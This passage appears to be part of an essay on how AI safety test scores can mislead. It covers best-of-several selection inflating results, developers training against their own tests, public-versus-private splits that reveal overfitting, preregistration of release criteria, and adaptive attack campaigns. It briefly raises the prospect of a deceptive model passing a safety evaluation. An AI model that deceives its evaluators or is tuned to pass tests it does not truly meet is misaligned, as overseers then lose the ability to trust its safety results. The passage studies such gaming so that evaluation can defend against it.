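Any score that matters gives developers a reason to improve the score itself, which they can do without cheating. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model, each with a true harm rate of 4%, on 500 requests and releases the one that scores best. If the results vary independently, the released version will score about 2.7% on average, although it is no safer than the other nine. The effect is smaller if every version is tested on the same requests. The developer can avoid the problem by running a final test only on the chosen version.

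A safety test gives readers little reason to trust a model if an unsafe model would also pass it. A pass is also weaker evidence if the developer kept training the model until it passed, because the result is then less surprising. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a related doubt about the Claude 4 system card, asking whether a company that released a deceptive model, wrongly believing it had checked enough, would publish much the same card. nostalgebraist didn't think Claude 4 was such a model, but little of that confidence came from evidence in the card.

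Keeping scores secret wouldn't remove the incentive. Developers would still train against their own tests, and outsiders couldn't tell. Publishing several measures makes the problem easier to see. Since the invented regression set is split at random, its public and private halves should be about equally hard. If a release gives harmful answers to 1% of the public half and 5% of the private half, the developer has probably trained on the public prompts or very similar ones. It would also be a warning sign if harmful answers became less common for the original requests but not for the calm rewordings.

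Kaur also proposes that developers register the types of harm, the sampling plan and the release criteria before they see any results. This would prevent them from choosing the most flattering test afterwards, though they could still train for the test.

The objection is weakest for adaptive campaigns, because a model does well in them only by resisting attacks that the developer didn't foresee, which is much closer to what customers want. The developer could still tune the model to one attacking program, so evaluators should replace that program from time to time.
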